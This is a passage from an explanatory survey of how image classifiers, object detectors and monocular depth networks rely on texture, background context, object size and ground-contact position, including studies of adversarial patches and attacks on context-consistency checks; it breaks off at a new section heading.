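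This also helps explain why adversarial inputs transfer between networks, since networks trained on similar data can learn the same fragile patterns. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the relabelled images. The better an architecture learned from them, the more often perturbations computed for a ResNet-50 fooled an ordinary network of that architecture. They do not claim that every adversarial error arises this way. Preetum Nakkiran constructed perturbations that did not transfer, and a network trained on images altered this way did not learn to classify normal images well.

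### Why these patterns need not be texture

Ilyas and colleagues call a feature non-robust if a small change in pixel values can reverse it. This differs from texture, which is a repeated fine pattern on a surface. A zebra's stripes are texture, but changing each pixel by 8 brightness steps out of 255 will not remove them. A very slight change in brightness from one side of a picture to the other could be a non-robust feature, although it has no repeating pattern.

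People can also recognise many textures easily. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023), which disputes the account by Ilyas and colleagues, describes non-robust features as noise-like and meaningless to people, a description that does not fit fur or elephant skin well. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) suggests that people may miss the patterns because their eyesight is not sharp enough or because they cannot take in fine detail spread over a whole image.

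Some non-robust features may still be related to visible texture. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) distinguishes two kinds of pattern: small ones that look meaningless alone but occur with recognisable ones, and artefacts of the dataset. A fragment of fur might be the first kind, and a trace left by a camera the second. The relabelling experiment cannot distinguish them, because it only tests whether the perturbations predict the class.

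### Natural adversarial examples

Natural adversarial examples are unaltered photographs that models confidently misclassify. The standard collection, ImageNet-A, has 7,500 of them in 200 classes. *Err on the Side of Texture* (Hoak, Sheatsley and McDaniel, 2024) reports that photographs with the same wrong label often had similar textures. For instance, several photographs that ResNet-50 classified as honeycomb showed unrelated things but had similar patterns.

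To measure this, they first gave ResNet-50 362,880 synthetic pictures of textures in 56 categories, such as striped, grid and fluffy. The network classified more than 25,000 of these as some object with over 96% confidence. The team then scored the association between texture i and object class j:

$$\text{TAV}_{ij} = P(j\mid i)\,(1-H_i)\;P(i\mid j)\,(1-H_j)$$

Here P(j|i) is the share of pictures of texture i that the network classified as object j, and P(i|j) is the share of "object j" answers that came from texture i. The entropy Hᵢ is low when the network classifies texture i as only a few objects, and Hⱼ is low when "object j" answers come from only a few textures. The strongest pairs often make sense, such as grids and window screens.

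The method assigns each real photograph the texture whose scores best match the network's output probabilities. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, networks were up to 66% more accurate when the assigned texture was the usual one for the object's class. On ImageNet-A, the assigned texture was not the usual one for the true class in more than 90% of photographs. In up to 60% of cases, it was the usual one for the class the network wrongly chose. Hoak and colleagues conclude that texture bias explains natural adversarial examples.

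The evidence does not fully support that conclusion, because the method infers the texture from the network's own answer. Suppose a network mistakes a beetle for a honeycomb because of its colour. The output probabilities will be concentrated on "honeycomb", so the method will probably assign a texture that usually produces that answer, even though texture did not cause the mistake. The method will therefore tend to assign the "wrong" texture to misclassified photographs, whatever caused the error. The same problem affects the accuracy gap on ordinary photographs.

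Hoak and colleagues checked the assigned textures against human judgement. Ten graduate students each looked at 200 ordinary ImageNet photographs and picked the best match for each from four textures. They agreed with the method 61% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Agreement was over 90% for "hairy" and "fluffy" but only 13% for "cobwebbed". The method evidently detects something about visible texture, but the figure of 90% does not measure the share of errors that texture causes. To estimate that share, an experimenter would have to change the texture in the ImageNet-A photographs, keep the object and background, and count how many errors disappear.

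### Visible changes to texture and colour

An attacker limited to changing each pixel by a few brightness steps cannot repaint an object. Bhattad, Chong and colleagues dropped this limit in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* (2020). One of their attacks recoloured a photograph and another gave it texture from a different image. Both were meant to make a classifier fail while the picture still looked realistic to people. The attacks were effective against defences that compress or simplify the image, and also against an adversarially trained network. Their success against the trained network is not very surprising, since adversarial training usually covers only small pixel changes and a new colour scheme is a large one.

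These results show that large changes of colour or texture can make a classifier mislabel an image, but the cause may differ from that of the elephant-skinned cat error. The network's label for the cat matches the new texture, whereas an optimised texture can produce an unrelated label. The optimised texture may contain the same barely visible patterns that Ilyas and colleagues studied. One way to test this would be to apply the same texture without optimising it and see whether the error remains.

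Later attacks search the images a generator can produce, so shape, texture and colour can change together. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) cites one such attack, by Lapid, Mizrahi and Sipper (2026), which used natural-looking images against object detectors without access to their gradients. Such attacks may be harder to notice than a patch of computed noise, but because several cues change at once, they reveal little about texture in particular.

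### Adversarial training and shape

If texture makes networks easy to fool, a network that relies on shape should be harder to fool. Geirhos and colleagues reported in 2018 that networks with a higher shape bias were more robust to many image distortions, including ones absent from their training. However, distortions such as noise, blur and frost are not designed to fool a particular network, so a network that resists them may not resist an attacker.

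Adversarially trained networks resist attackers and also favour shape on cue-conflict images. Chen, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs*, compared three standard networks with adversarially trained versions of the same architectures. Each cell in the table gives the figure for the standard network first, then the figure for the adversarially trained one. The last column covers only photographs that both versions classified correctly before distortion.

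| Architecture | Shape bias | Accuracy under attack | Accuracy on ImageNet | Accuracy on distorted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 26% → 65% | 0.2% → 22% | 57% → 40% | 35% → 45% |
| GoogLeNet | 25% → 66% | 0.1% → 31% | 70% → 44% | 58% → 39% |
| ResNet-50 | 22% → 70% | 0.4% → 36% | 76% → 58% | 57% → 49% |

Shape bias rose sharply in all three adversarially trained networks, but two of them became worse at handling ordinary distortions. The networks also became better at recognising silhouettes, though ResNet-50 still identified only 22% of them, up from 4%.

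Something other than shape may protect adversarially trained networks. Chen and colleagues found that these networks' first-layer filters were smoother and, in AlexNet, let through less pixel-level noise. A filter that blocks fine noise would weaken many adversarial perturbations and probably some fine texture too, so the same change could raise both robustness and shape bias. Smoothness is not a complete explanation, because ResNet-50's filters became slightly rougher on average across all layers. The adversarially trained networks also had more units that responded to simple colours and textures, and few that specialised in shape. This fits Kim and colleagues' finding that adversarial training raised the shape-bias score without making networks more sensitive to shape.

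An earlier experiment separates the two properties more clearly. Zhang and Zhu (2019), in *Interpreting Adversarially Trained Convolutional Neural Networks*, trained ResNet-18 networks against attacks of different strengths and tested them on photographs with altered textures. They counted only photographs that a network had classified correctly in their original form. These are three of the networks that they trained on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller dataset with 200 classes:

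| Training | Accuracy under attack | Accuracy with altered texture |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.01% | 7.3% |
| Against perturbations of up to 1 brightness step | 0.18% | 18.3% |
| Against perturbations of up to 8 brightness steps | 14.3% | 18.8% |

Zhang and Zhu stopped training an ordinary network early so that its accuracy on normal images was similar to that of the adversarially trained networks. It scored only 7.2% on the altered textures, so lower accuracy on normal images does not explain why the adversarially trained networks depended less on the original texture. Zhang and Zhu suggest that reliance on shape partly explains why adversarially trained networks are robust, but training against the weak attack made their network much less dependent on the original texture and gave it almost no protection.

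### Raising shape bias directly

A better test of whether shape bias causes robustness is to raise shape bias by several methods and see whether robustness also increases. Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021) did this in *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?*, using ResNet-18 and 20 ImageNet classes. They turned photographs into edge maps, which are black-and-white outline drawings, and repainted both photographs and edge maps in the styles of paintings. Every network also learned from ordinary photographs. The table lists the networks by how often they chose shape on 100 cue-conflict images and gives their average accuracy over 15 kinds of distortion.

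| Images used in training | Shape answers | Texture answers | Accuracy on distorted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs only | 11 | 39 | 64.7% |
| Repainted edge maps blended with photographs | 22 | 13 | 79.0% |
| Repainted photographs | 34 | 2 | 77.6% |
| Edge maps | 46 | 15 | 62.0% |
| Repainted edge maps | 55 | 6 | 71.8% |
| Edge maps, then repainted photographs | 62 | 5 | 71.6% |

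Training on edge maps quadrupled the number of shape answers but slightly lowered accuracy on distorted images. The most robust network gave fewer shape answers than any other except the ordinary one. All four networks trained on repainted images did better than the two that were not. Mummadi and colleagues therefore attribute the benefit of stylised training to the variety of styles and regard the rise in shape bias as a by-product.

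They also found that an ordinary network already had much of what it needed to recognize blurred images. When they used blurred images to adjust only the settings that scale and shift its internal signals, leaving its filters unchanged, its accuracy on blurred images rose from 43% to 77%. The experiment is good evidence against the idea that shape bias by itself protects networks from common distortions, but it did not include adversarial attacks. *Clarifying Myths About the Relationship Between Shape Bias, Accuracy, and Robustness* (2024) also treats the claim that shape bias makes networks more robust as an unproven hypothesis.

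In *Shape Defense Against Adversarial Attacks*, Borji (2020) gave networks an edge map along with each image, trained them adversarially, and recalculated the edge map after the attacker had changed the image. On CIFAR-10, this raised accuracy from 45% to 66% under a 40-step attack that could change brightness by up to 8 levels. The average improvement against this attack across ten datasets was about 29%. Accuracy did not improve significantly on a set of dog breeds, where Borji suggests that texture matters more than shape.

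The gain depended heavily on recalculating the edges. Without that step, the same CIFAR-10 network reached only 16% accuracy under attack. The edge detector makes a yes-or-no decision about each pixel, so an attacker cannot calculate how a small pixel change affects the result. An attack can therefore fail even when the network is vulnerable, making the network look more secure than it is. When Borji replaced the detector with a neural network whose smooth values allow that calculation, attacks completely fooled a classifier trained on the new detector's edges. Those attacks did not transfer well to the original detector, so it may offer some real protection.

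### Comparisons across many models

*Alignment and Adversarial Robustness* (Hoak, Li and McDaniel, 2025) tested whether human-like vision is generally related to resistance to attack. It compared 118 models' scores on 106 tests, including similarity to recordings from the visual cortex and to human behaviour, with their accuracy under a standard set of four attacks. Average similarity to human behaviour explained at most 7% of the variation in robustness, and average similarity to the recordings at most 13%. Scores on many of the individual behavioural tests correlated negatively with robustness under the stronger attacks.

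Cue-conflict tests were among the exceptions. Models that gave more shape answers tended to be more robust, and the correlation was strong. But the 118 models include several adversarially trained ones, which would be expected to score well on both measures for the reasons above, and even a few such models could strengthen the correlation considerably. Repeating the analysis without them, or comparing models that differ only in shape bias, would help check this. Hoak and colleagues also kept the attacks weak, at no more than 1 brightness step, so that the models' scores would spread out rather than all fall to zero.

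Robust networks can also differ from people in what they recognise. Reznik and colleagues generated 1,008 images on which two adversarially trained networks confidently disagreed, and asked 60 people to choose between the two networks' answers. Each of the four networks in the study matched individual people's choices about half the time (48.6% to 51.3%), while the majority choice of the other participants matched an individual's choice at least 85% of the time. The average of about 50% follows from the design, because a person who agreed with one network disagreed with the other. The more informative result is that no network stood out, although their accuracy under attack ranged from 42% to 62%. The team also tested 17 other robust networks that were not used to make the images. These agreed with people 67.3% of the time on average, while two people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time.

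## Background, surrounding objects and size

In a blurred photograph, a computer mouse can look much like a bar of soap, but a keyboard beside it usually makes clear which it is. The keyboard is part of the scene context, which is everything in the image except the object itself. Context also affects an object's expected size. For example, a mouse should look smaller than the keyboard.

Probability theory gives a standard for how much context should count. Let o be the object's appearance and s its surroundings, and suppose that the two are independent once the class is known. The odds of class A over class B are then

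$$\frac{P(A\mid o,s)}{P(B\mid o,s)} = \frac{P(o\mid A)}{P(o\mid B)} \times \frac{P(s\mid A)}{P(s\mid B)} \times \frac{P(A)}{P(B)}$$

Suppose computer mice and bars of soap are equally common in photographs, but keyboards appear 20 times as often beside mice as beside soap. If a blurred object beside a keyboard fits both classes equally well, the odds are 20 to 1 that it is a mouse. If the object is sharp and its appearance favours soap by 1,000 to 1, the odds are 50 to 1 that it is soap. Context should therefore matter most when the object is hard to see. It misleads a model when it gets more weight than these odds justify, or when the ratios in the training data don't hold for new images.

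A classifier usually pools evidence from the whole image rather than explicitly calculating these odds, so grass and hide can both raise the score for "cow". In an example from *Machine vision benefits from human contextual expectations*, kitchen scenes always contain a microwave oven, so a network may learn the kitchen as part of the oven. People often see an object move or leave while the scene stays the same, so they can learn the two separately.

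### Animals in unfamiliar places

*Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) shows the labels a commercial service gave to several photographs of cows. The service returned "cow" with 99% confidence for a cow in a pasture. For a cow on a beach, its top five labels included "water" and "seashore" but no animal.

To measure the problem, the team used images from camera traps, which are fixed cameras triggered by heat or movement. The background at each site barely changes, so a network can easily learn it. The dataset had 57,868 images, covering 15 classes of animal, from 20 sites in the American Southwest with broadly the same species. The team trained a classifier on images from ten sites, then tested it on images from other days at those sites and from nine new sites.

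| Input to the classifier | Error at familiar sites | Error at new sites |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 19.06% | 41.04% |
| Animal cropped from the image | 8.14% | 19.56% |

Cropping removed most of the background and halved the error, but the error at new sites was still more than twice as high as at familiar ones. Crops still contain some background, but the sites also differed in lighting, camera type and viewing angle, so the whole gap can't be attributed to reliance on background. Training on more images from the same sites did little to close the gap. Accuracy on cropped animals at new sites rose from 83.0% with half of each site's training images to 83.4% with all of them.

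Models' ability to find animals carried over to new places better than their ability to name them. Beery and colleagues also tested object detectors, which draw a box around each object. They measured performance by mean average precision (mAP), which is higher when a detector finds more of the objects and makes fewer false detections. It fell only from about 77% at familiar sites to about 71% at new ones. Beery, Morris and Yang (2019), in *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review*, used this difference by first running a general animal detector, then training a species classifier on a smaller set of labelled local images. Researchers still use the 2018 images to test recognition across regions, for example in *WildIng* (2026).

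### Swapped backgrounds

Camera-trap photographs vary in many ways at once. In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) changed only the background, by cutting objects out of ImageNet photographs and pasting them onto backgrounds from other photographs. They grouped the pictures into nine broad classes, such as dog, insect and vehicle.

Cutting and pasting can itself cause errors, so the team compared two kinds of composite. In one the new background came from a photograph of the same class, and in the other from a photograph of a random class. They defined the background gap as

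$$\text{background gap} = \text{accuracy}_{\text{same class}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{random class}}$$

An ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 classified 96.2% of the original pictures correctly, 82.3% of those with a same-class background and 76.3% of those with a random one. The background gap is the difference between the last two figures, 6.0 points. Comparing the random backgrounds with the originals instead would have made the effect look more than three times as large. The gap ranged from 6 to 14 points across the ImageNet-trained networks, and from 13 to 22 points across networks trained on the nine classes alone. Neither the finer classes of ImageNet nor its greater size explained much of this difference.

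Backgrounds alone also carried plenty of information. Networks trained only on pictures with the object removed reached about 40% to 50% accuracy, compared with 11% by chance. A network trained on ordinary pictures needed the background to classify about 35% of such pictures correctly.

Xiao and colleagues found that 87.5% of the objects were vulnerable to an adversarially chosen background, meaning that at least one background made the network predict the background's class instead of the object's. This figure is not the success rate of a random background. Some backgrounds were much more effective than others, and the best insect background made a ResNet-50 classify 52% of non-insect objects as insects. An attacker can find such backgrounds by trying many photographs, without computing a pattern.

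Training on randomly swapped backgrounds raised accuracy on such images by 17.3 points and nearly closed the gap, but it somewhat lowered accuracy on the original pictures. Adversarial training did not help, so it evidently does not make networks ignore misleading cues in general. More accurate ImageNet networks tended to do better both on backgrounds alone and on images with misleading backgrounds. A network can therefore get more information from the background while depending on it less.

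### Degrees of mismatch

A wolf pasted onto the background of a husky photograph is less mismatched than a wolf pasted onto the background of a television photograph. In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) measured how accuracy changes with the degree of mismatch. They removed the objects from 1,137 ImageNet photographs, used software under human supervision to fill the holes, and pasted in objects from 918 classes.

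Their measure of mismatch comes from the last layer of a classifier, which stores a list of weights for each class. If wᵢ and wⱼ are the lists for the pasted object's class and the background's original class, the distance is

$$d_{ij} = 1 - \frac{w_i \cdot w_j}{\|w_i\|\,\|w_j\|}$$

The distance between two classes is small when a classifier uses similar features to recognise both. Researchers put the distances from ten networks on a common scale and averaged them. They then tested 35 models, including convolutional networks, vision transformers and CLIP. As the distance between object and background grew, accuracy fell in every model, even CLIP, which is trained on captions. The drop from the most to the least related backgrounds was about 9 to 19 percentage points.

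If distances are derived from classifiers, a decline in classifiers' performance might simply follow from how distance was measured. Bersch and colleagues therefore derived distances from models that had learned their features without ImageNet's labels, and found the same decline. However, these distances still used ImageNet classes, and distances based on a dictionary-like hierarchy of words produced different curves. The result therefore applies to classes that share visual features, and doesn't establish that stranger combinations are always harder.

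These models still rely on backgrounds. When the object was removed, six representative networks named its exact class from the background alone 13.3% of the time, compared with 0.1% for a random guess among ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Placing objects on black, white or noise backgrounds lowered accuracy by about 12 to 16 points compared with the original photographs. The sizes of these effects cannot be compared directly with the 2020 figures because the classes and composites differ. The tested models are image classifiers and CLIP, so the results do not describe the large vision-language models that answer questions about pictures.

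For some backgrounds, accuracy instead rose with distance. These were more often scenes with human surroundings than natural scenes. Bersch and colleagues suggest that natural scenes look more uniform and so create stronger expectations, but they did not test this.

They also examined a vision transformer, ViT-B/16, to find where it lost track of the object. In most of the additional errors at greater distances, few image patches contained evidence for the object. In a smaller group, many patches supported the correct class but the network's final summary of the image did not. The team tested a rule that sometimes replaced the network's first answer with its second, depending partly on how tightly the supporting patches clustered. It corrected 4,277 errors of this kind and made 456 correct answers wrong. The team chose the rule's settings using the same images, so the net gain of 5.7 points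 may be overstated.

### The elephant in the living room

Object detectors label every object in a scene, so one object can change the label given to another. Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018), in *The Elephant in the Room*, pasted an elephant into a photograph of a living room and moved it around. The detector missed the elephant in many positions and labelled it a chair in one. It also stopped detecting a cup and a book elsewhere in the picture, and changed the label of a chair to couch.

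The team repeated the test with 29 images, moving a pasted object in steps of five pixels. They matched the detection boxes from before and after pasting and scored their overlap from 0 to 1. To rule out simple obstruction, they did a separate count that excluded positions where the pasted object covered any of the original detections. The score fell below 0.5 in 4.5% of the remaining positions. It fell below 0.99 in 22.4%, but that threshold counts even a tiny shift in a box as a change.

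The elephant may have caused the detector's errors for reasons other than being out of place in a living room. Copying an object to another place in the same photograph also caused errors, and Rosenfeld and colleagues list several explanations that do not involve the meaning of the scene. Pasting creates unnatural edges. Detectors also delete boxes that overlap a more confident one, so if the elephant causes one box to be deleted, another that it had suppressed may reappear, and the effect can spread across the picture.

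A detector may also mix features of an object with features of its surroundings. In one photograph, a detector labeled a partly hidden cat as a zebra. Blanking everything outside the cat's bounding box did not change the label, but also blanking the non-cat pixels inside the box corrected it to "cat". Random noise outside the box changed the label to "dog". The noise did not depict a scene, so distant pixels can change a prediction without suggesting any particular context.

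### Patches away from the target

An attacker can exploit the influence of distant pixels. Saha, Subramanya and colleagues (2019), in *Role of Spatial Context in Adversarial Robustness for Object Detection*, optimised a patch in the corner of an image to stop the detector YOLOv2 from recognising one category, such as people or trains. The patch covered less than 6% of the image and touched no object of that category.

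The optimised patch lowered mAP from 76.04% to 55.42%. A white patch, a patch of random noise and an out-of-context image patch left it almost unchanged, at 76.33%, 76.20% and 75.93%. The loss from the optimised patch ranged from about 35 points for trains to about 5 for dining tables. These tests used a new optimised patch for each image. A single patch for each category, tested on images not used to design it, had a similar average effect. On street scenes from a driving dataset, these category patches lowered the score for cars from 59.0% to 31.8% and for people from 51.7% to 34.2%. These were white-box attacks on image files, so the figures do not measure how well a printed patch would work on a road.

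Saha and colleagues attribute the attack to contextual reasoning. Their evidence supports this if "context" means any influence from outside the object. When they narrowed the region that the later layers could use, the optimised patch had no effect, although the score on clean images was only 59.55%. But the out-of-context patch had almost no effect, and the experiment doesn't show that the optimised patch resembled a setting in which trains are rare. The optimised patch may have worked because the detector uses a wide area of the image, which would let a pattern unlike anything in ordinary scenes affect detection from outside the object.

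A more practical defence penalised the detector during training when regions outside an object's box influenced its output. This kept the score on clean images at 76.09% and raised the score under the single-patch attack from 56.24% to 64.84%. Using a separate network to detect the patch was less dependable. It found the patch in 98% of attacked images, but in only 6% when the patch was optimised to fool both networks.

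### Checking whether the objects belong together

Context can also help expose an attack. If an attacker makes a detector label one car in a busy street as a boat, that label conflicts with the other objects in the scene. *Connecting the Dots* (2020) describes a check for such conflicts. It tests whether neighbouring regions of an object lead to consistent predictions, and whether the objects plausibly occur together in those positions and at those relative sizes.

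The check generally worked better in scenes with more objects, because there were more relations to test. It also worked better when a falsely detected object overlapped a real one. An attacker who changes a single label may leave evidence elsewhere in the scene, but a picture with one isolated object contains little such evidence. A real but unusual scene, such as a cow on a beach, could plausibly set off a false alarm.

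The more serious weakness is that an attacker can plan for the consistency check. *ADC* (2021) optimises attacks both to fool the detector and to pass the check. On two standard datasets, the attacks typically fooled the detector more than 85% of the time and evaded the check more than 80% of the time. Some attacks assumed full knowledge of the system, and others only partial knowledge.

Cai, Rane and colleagues (2022) showed in *Zero-Query Transfer Attacks on Context-Aware Object Detectors* that attackers don't need to see the target system's answers. Their method first chooses wrong labels for several objects that fit together. In a street scene, for example, it might label both a car and the bus beside it as boats, so that the pair looks normal. The attacker then perturbs the image to produce these labels and relies on the perturbation transferring to the target. Against a detector with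 a consistency check, this succeeded significantly more often than attacks that ignored context. It also did better than a competing method that could query the target up to three times.

An attack may work better when the labels it produces form a plausible combination, even if no defence checks whether they do. In *Context-Aware Transfer Attacks for Object Detection*, Cai, Xie and colleagues (2021) planned attacks on unseen detectors using information about which objects occur together and at what relative positions and sizes. These attacks succeeded up to 20 percentage points more often than earlier methods. One likely reason is that the detectors also use these relations, so a false label is easier to produce when the surrounding labels support it.

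### Objects of the wrong size

People use expectations about size when they search a scene. In *Humans, but Not Deep Neural Networks, Often Miss Giant Targets in Scenes*, Eckstein, Koehler and colleagues (2017) asked 60 students to look for objects such as a toothbrush or a parking meter in computer-generated scenes. Each student read the name of the object, saw a scene for one second and reported whether the object was there. It was present in half of the 42 scenes, and in a third of those it was three to four times too large for its surroundings, though still in its usual place.

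A larger target ought to be easier to see, but people missed the giant ones more often. The team measured performance with a standard index of detectability:

$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

H is the share of targets that people reported, F is the share of scenes without a target in which they reported one, and z converts each share to a position on the normal curve. The index was 2.09 for normal targets and 1.68 for giant ones. Even when people's eyes landed on the target, they missed 24% of the giant targets and 12% of the normal ones, so looking in the wrong place did not explain the difference. When the whole scene was enlarged along with the target, people found the target almost every time.

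The team then tested three detectors, Faster R-CNN, R-FCN and YOLO, on 12 of these scenes and 31 new ones. When the target was too large, the probability that the networks gave it did not fall. In one photograph, Faster R-CNN gave a probability of 0.5 that a computer keyboard near a person's hand was a cell phone, although the keyboard was five times larger than the hand. Another 60 people, who saw this and similar photographs for one second, rarely made such mistakes.

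The odds formula shows how the same expectation can have both effects. Suppose the keyboard's shape and position favour "phone" by 10 to 1, but objects of that size relative to a hand are 1,000 times as common among keyboards as among phones. Including size changes the odds to 100 to 1 in favour of "keyboard". If the object were actually a giant phone, the same factor would count against the correct answer. Eckstein and colleagues argue that people gain more from this strategy than they lose, because giant toothbrushes are rare and objects that merely resemble the target are common. The disadvantage for giant targets also shrank in the last block of trials as people adapted.

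Lacking a size expectation helped the detectors with giant targets and hurt them with keyboards. A network can depend heavily on background and still lack this expectation, because it can learn what usually surrounds a phone without learning how large the phone should be beside a hand. The same phone covers more or less of the image depending on its distance, so a detector has to accept a wide range of sizes. To judge whether the size is right, it must compare the phone with other objects or estimate its distance, and apparent size is itself a cue to distance. The task also differs from the classic size illusions, in which surrounding shapes change how large something looks.

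The evidence about people is stronger than the evidence about networks. Five of the photographs contained the target and five did not. The team chose the five without it to illustrate the networks' mistakes, so they do not show how common such mistakes are. The detectors date from 2017 or earlier. They processed the whole image, whereas people had one second and saw sharply only where they looked. *Could simplified stimuli change how the brain performs visual search tasks?* suggests that the kind of network matters too. On simple search displays, detection networks performed almost perfectly regardless of the number of items, while a network built to give one label per image showed limits like those of people.

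## How networks judge distance from one image

A network that estimates the distance to a car from one photograph could use the car's apparent size, since most cars are roughly the same height. It could also use how high in the image the tyres meet the road, since roads are fairly flat and a camera fixed to a vehicle stays at about the same height above them. An experimenter can use a simple formula to calculate the distance each cue implies, then compare it with the network's estimate.

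### Two formulas for distance

A simple model of a camera is a small hole with a flat sensor behind it. Light passes through the hole in straight lines, so an object and its image form two triangles of the same shape. Let f be the focal length, which is the distance from the hole to the sensor, expressed in pixels. If an object of true height H at distance Z has height h in the image, then h/f = H/Z, and therefore

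$$Z = \frac{fH}{h}$$

Now suppose that the camera is level, at height Y above flat ground. A ground contact point at distance Z is Y below the camera, and its image lies y pixels below the horizon. The same triangles give y/f = Y/Z, so

$$Z = \frac{fY}{y}$$

Suppose a camera with f = 720 pixels is mounted 1.65 metres above the road. A car 1.5 metres high appears 54 pixels tall, and its tyres meet the road 59.4 pixels below the horizon. The size rule gives a distance of 720 × 1.5 / 54 = 20 metres, and the position rule gives 720 × 1.65 / 59.4 = 20 metres.

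If someone edits the photograph so that the car is the same size but only 29.7 pixels below the horizon, the size rule still gives 20 metres but the position rule gives 40. An ordinary car on the road could not produce this picture, because the vehicle would have to be 3 metres high or hover about 80 centimetres above the road.

The two rules are about equally sensitive to small measurement errors. An error of one pixel changes the estimated distance by about Z²/(fH) under the size rule and Z²/(fY) under the position rule, or 0.37 and 0.34 metres in the example. But the size rule requires the network to recognise the object and use a typical height for it. A car 1.8 metres high at 24 metres also appears 54 pixels tall, so a network using a height of 1.5 metres would place it at 20 metres.

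The position rule works for any object on the ground, but it requires a known camera height, a known horizon and a visible point where the object touches the ground. If the lowest visible part of the car is a bumper 30 centimetres above the road, the rule gives a distance of 24.4 metres instead of 20.

### Cars pasted into driving scenes

In *How Do Neural Networks See Depth in Single Images?*, van Dijk and de Croon (2019) edited photographs from KITTI, a collection of scenes recorded from a car, to find out which rule networks follow. They tested four early convolutional networks. MonoDepth had learned depth from pairs of images taken side by side, and the other three had learned from video or partly from measured depths.

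They cut out objects, mostly cars, and pasted them into empty places in other scenes, such as a free lane to the left. They then simulated distances up to three times the original, in steps of a tenth of the original. In one set of images, both the size and the position of the object changed, as they would in reality. In the other two sets, only the size or only the position changed. To keep the apparent length of the car from affecting the result, they averaged the estimated depth over a flat region on its front or rear.

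The table shows what each rule predicts when the simulated distance is three times the original.

| What changes in the image | Position rule | Size rule | Estimates from the networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position and size | 3 times as far | 3 times as far | Close to the expected distance in three networks, too far in one |
| Position only | 3 times as far | No change | Roughly followed position, with some over- or underestimation |
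| Size only | No change | 3 times as far | No change in any network |

All four networks therefore relied mainly on position. Size may still have had some influence, because removing it as a cue made the estimates less accurate and MonoDepth's more variable. But when position stayed fixed, even shrinking a car to a third of its size did not increase its estimated distance.

Van Dijk and de Croon do not know why the networks learned to use position, but they suggest that the training images may have varied too little, or that convolutional networks may handle changes of position more easily than changes of scale. The networks may also have learned to use position because they have to estimate the distance of the road as well as the cars. The position rule gives the distance of every point on a flat road, so a network that has learned the rule for the road can also use it for objects standing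 on the road.

### When the camera tilts

The position rule depends on where the horizon is. If a car brakes and its camera tips down by 0.8 degrees, the whole scene moves up in the image by about 10 pixels. A network that still used the usual horizon position would then place the car from the example at 24 metres instead of 20, and a car 40 metres away at 60. The error is larger for the farther car because the same 10 pixels are a larger share of its distance below the horizon in the image.

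Van Dijk and de Croon tested whether MonoDepth corrects for such changes. In each depth map, they fitted a line to the estimated depths of the road and extended it to infinite distance to find the implied horizon. They compared this with the true horizon, measured with a laser scanner. The regression slope was 0.60, where 1 would mean that the implied horizon moved as far as the true one and 0 would mean that it did not move, as if the camera were fixed.

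Errors in the laser measurements could have lowered this slope, and the true horizon varied by only about 10 pixels in either direction. Van Dijk and de Croon therefore also cropped the photographs at different heights, which moved the horizon by known amounts of up to 30 pixels. Their preprint, which covers only MonoDepth, gives a slope of 0.71 for this test. A network that corrected for 71% of a 10-pixel shift would still overestimate the distance to the car at 40 metres by about 4 metres.

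The other three networks also underestimated changes in pitch (tilting up or down), and all four underestimated changes in roll (tilting sideways). Cropping doesn't change the gap between a car and the horizon in the image, so a network that measured from the visible horizon should estimate the same distance to the car in every crop. The estimates changed, which suggests that the networks used the car's position within the frame.

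People use a more flexible reference than networks do when they judge distance. Van Dijk and de Croon cite an experiment in which Ooi and colleagues used prism glasses to alter what people saw. The participants judged distance from how far an object lay below eye level, where they expected the horizon to be, rather than from the visible horizon. Van Dijk and de Croon's preprint also describes an experiment by Epstein in which objects lower in view looked farther away when the background resembled a ceiling.

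### The shadow under the car

A network that uses the position rule has to detect an object and find where it meets the ground, but in principle it does not need to identify the object. When van Dijk and de Croon pasted a fridge and a dog into road images, MonoDepth did not reliably detect them, and its depth map showed flat road where they stood. When they added a dark shadow at the bottom of each object, the network detected both, although it detected the fridge only up to the gap between its two doors.

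MonoDepth also detected triangles pasted onto the road, including a plain black one, so an unfamiliar shape did not by itself prevent detection. The triangles' estimated distance seemed to depend on the position of their lowest point. Removing the inside of a car made little difference, but when the bottom edge was removed, the network detected only the car's two sides, as separate thin objects.

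In their preprint, van Dijk and de Croon concluded that the network needs a strong edge at the ground contact point. In the published paper, they narrowed this down by varying the brightness and thickness of the bottom edge in 60 scenes. A black edge at least 13 pixels thick brought the average distance estimate within 10% of that for a realistic object. A white edge with similar contrast against the road did not, so darkness seems to matter more than contrast. Nearly every car in KITTI has a dark shadow beneath it, so the shadow is a reliable cue in the training data but a shortcut that can fail for other objects on the road.

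Colour had little effect on MonoDepth's accuracy. On the original photographs, 84.1% of its estimates were within a factor of 1.25 of the true depth, compared with 83.1% in greyscale and 81.6% with false colours. The share fell to 69.1% when van Dijk and de Croon replaced each object with the average colour of its class, which removed texture and variation in brightness.

These tests of shadows and colours used only MonoDepth, and the other tests used four early convolutional networks, so the results do not establish how current depth networks work. But they show that a network can produce accurate depth maps while relying on a property of one camera and one kind of scene. Attackers can try to exploit this dependence by changing what appears at an object's lower edge.

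### The same tests on a transformer

The blog post *How Do Vision Transformers See Depth in Single Images?* repeats the tests on DPT, a depth network that contains a vision transformer. DPT still relied on the ground contact point, but less than MonoDepth did, and apparent size also contributed to its estimates. Neither network could estimate the change in distance from size alone.

DPT corrected better for camera pitch and detected the fridge without an added shadow. When only the inner part of a car was pasted into a scene, both networks estimated it to be about 2 to 4 metres farther away than the whole car. This fits the position rule, since the lowest visible part was higher in the image.

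DPT differs from MonoDepth in training data as well as architecture. It was trained first on a large mixture of datasets taken with different cameras, then on KITTI. No single camera height or horizon works for every image in such a mixture, so other cues become more useful during training. According to the blog post, this difference in training could explain the results. The post has not been peer reviewed, but its findings are evidence against treating MonoDepth's behaviour as a general property of depth networks.

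### Which pixels a network needs

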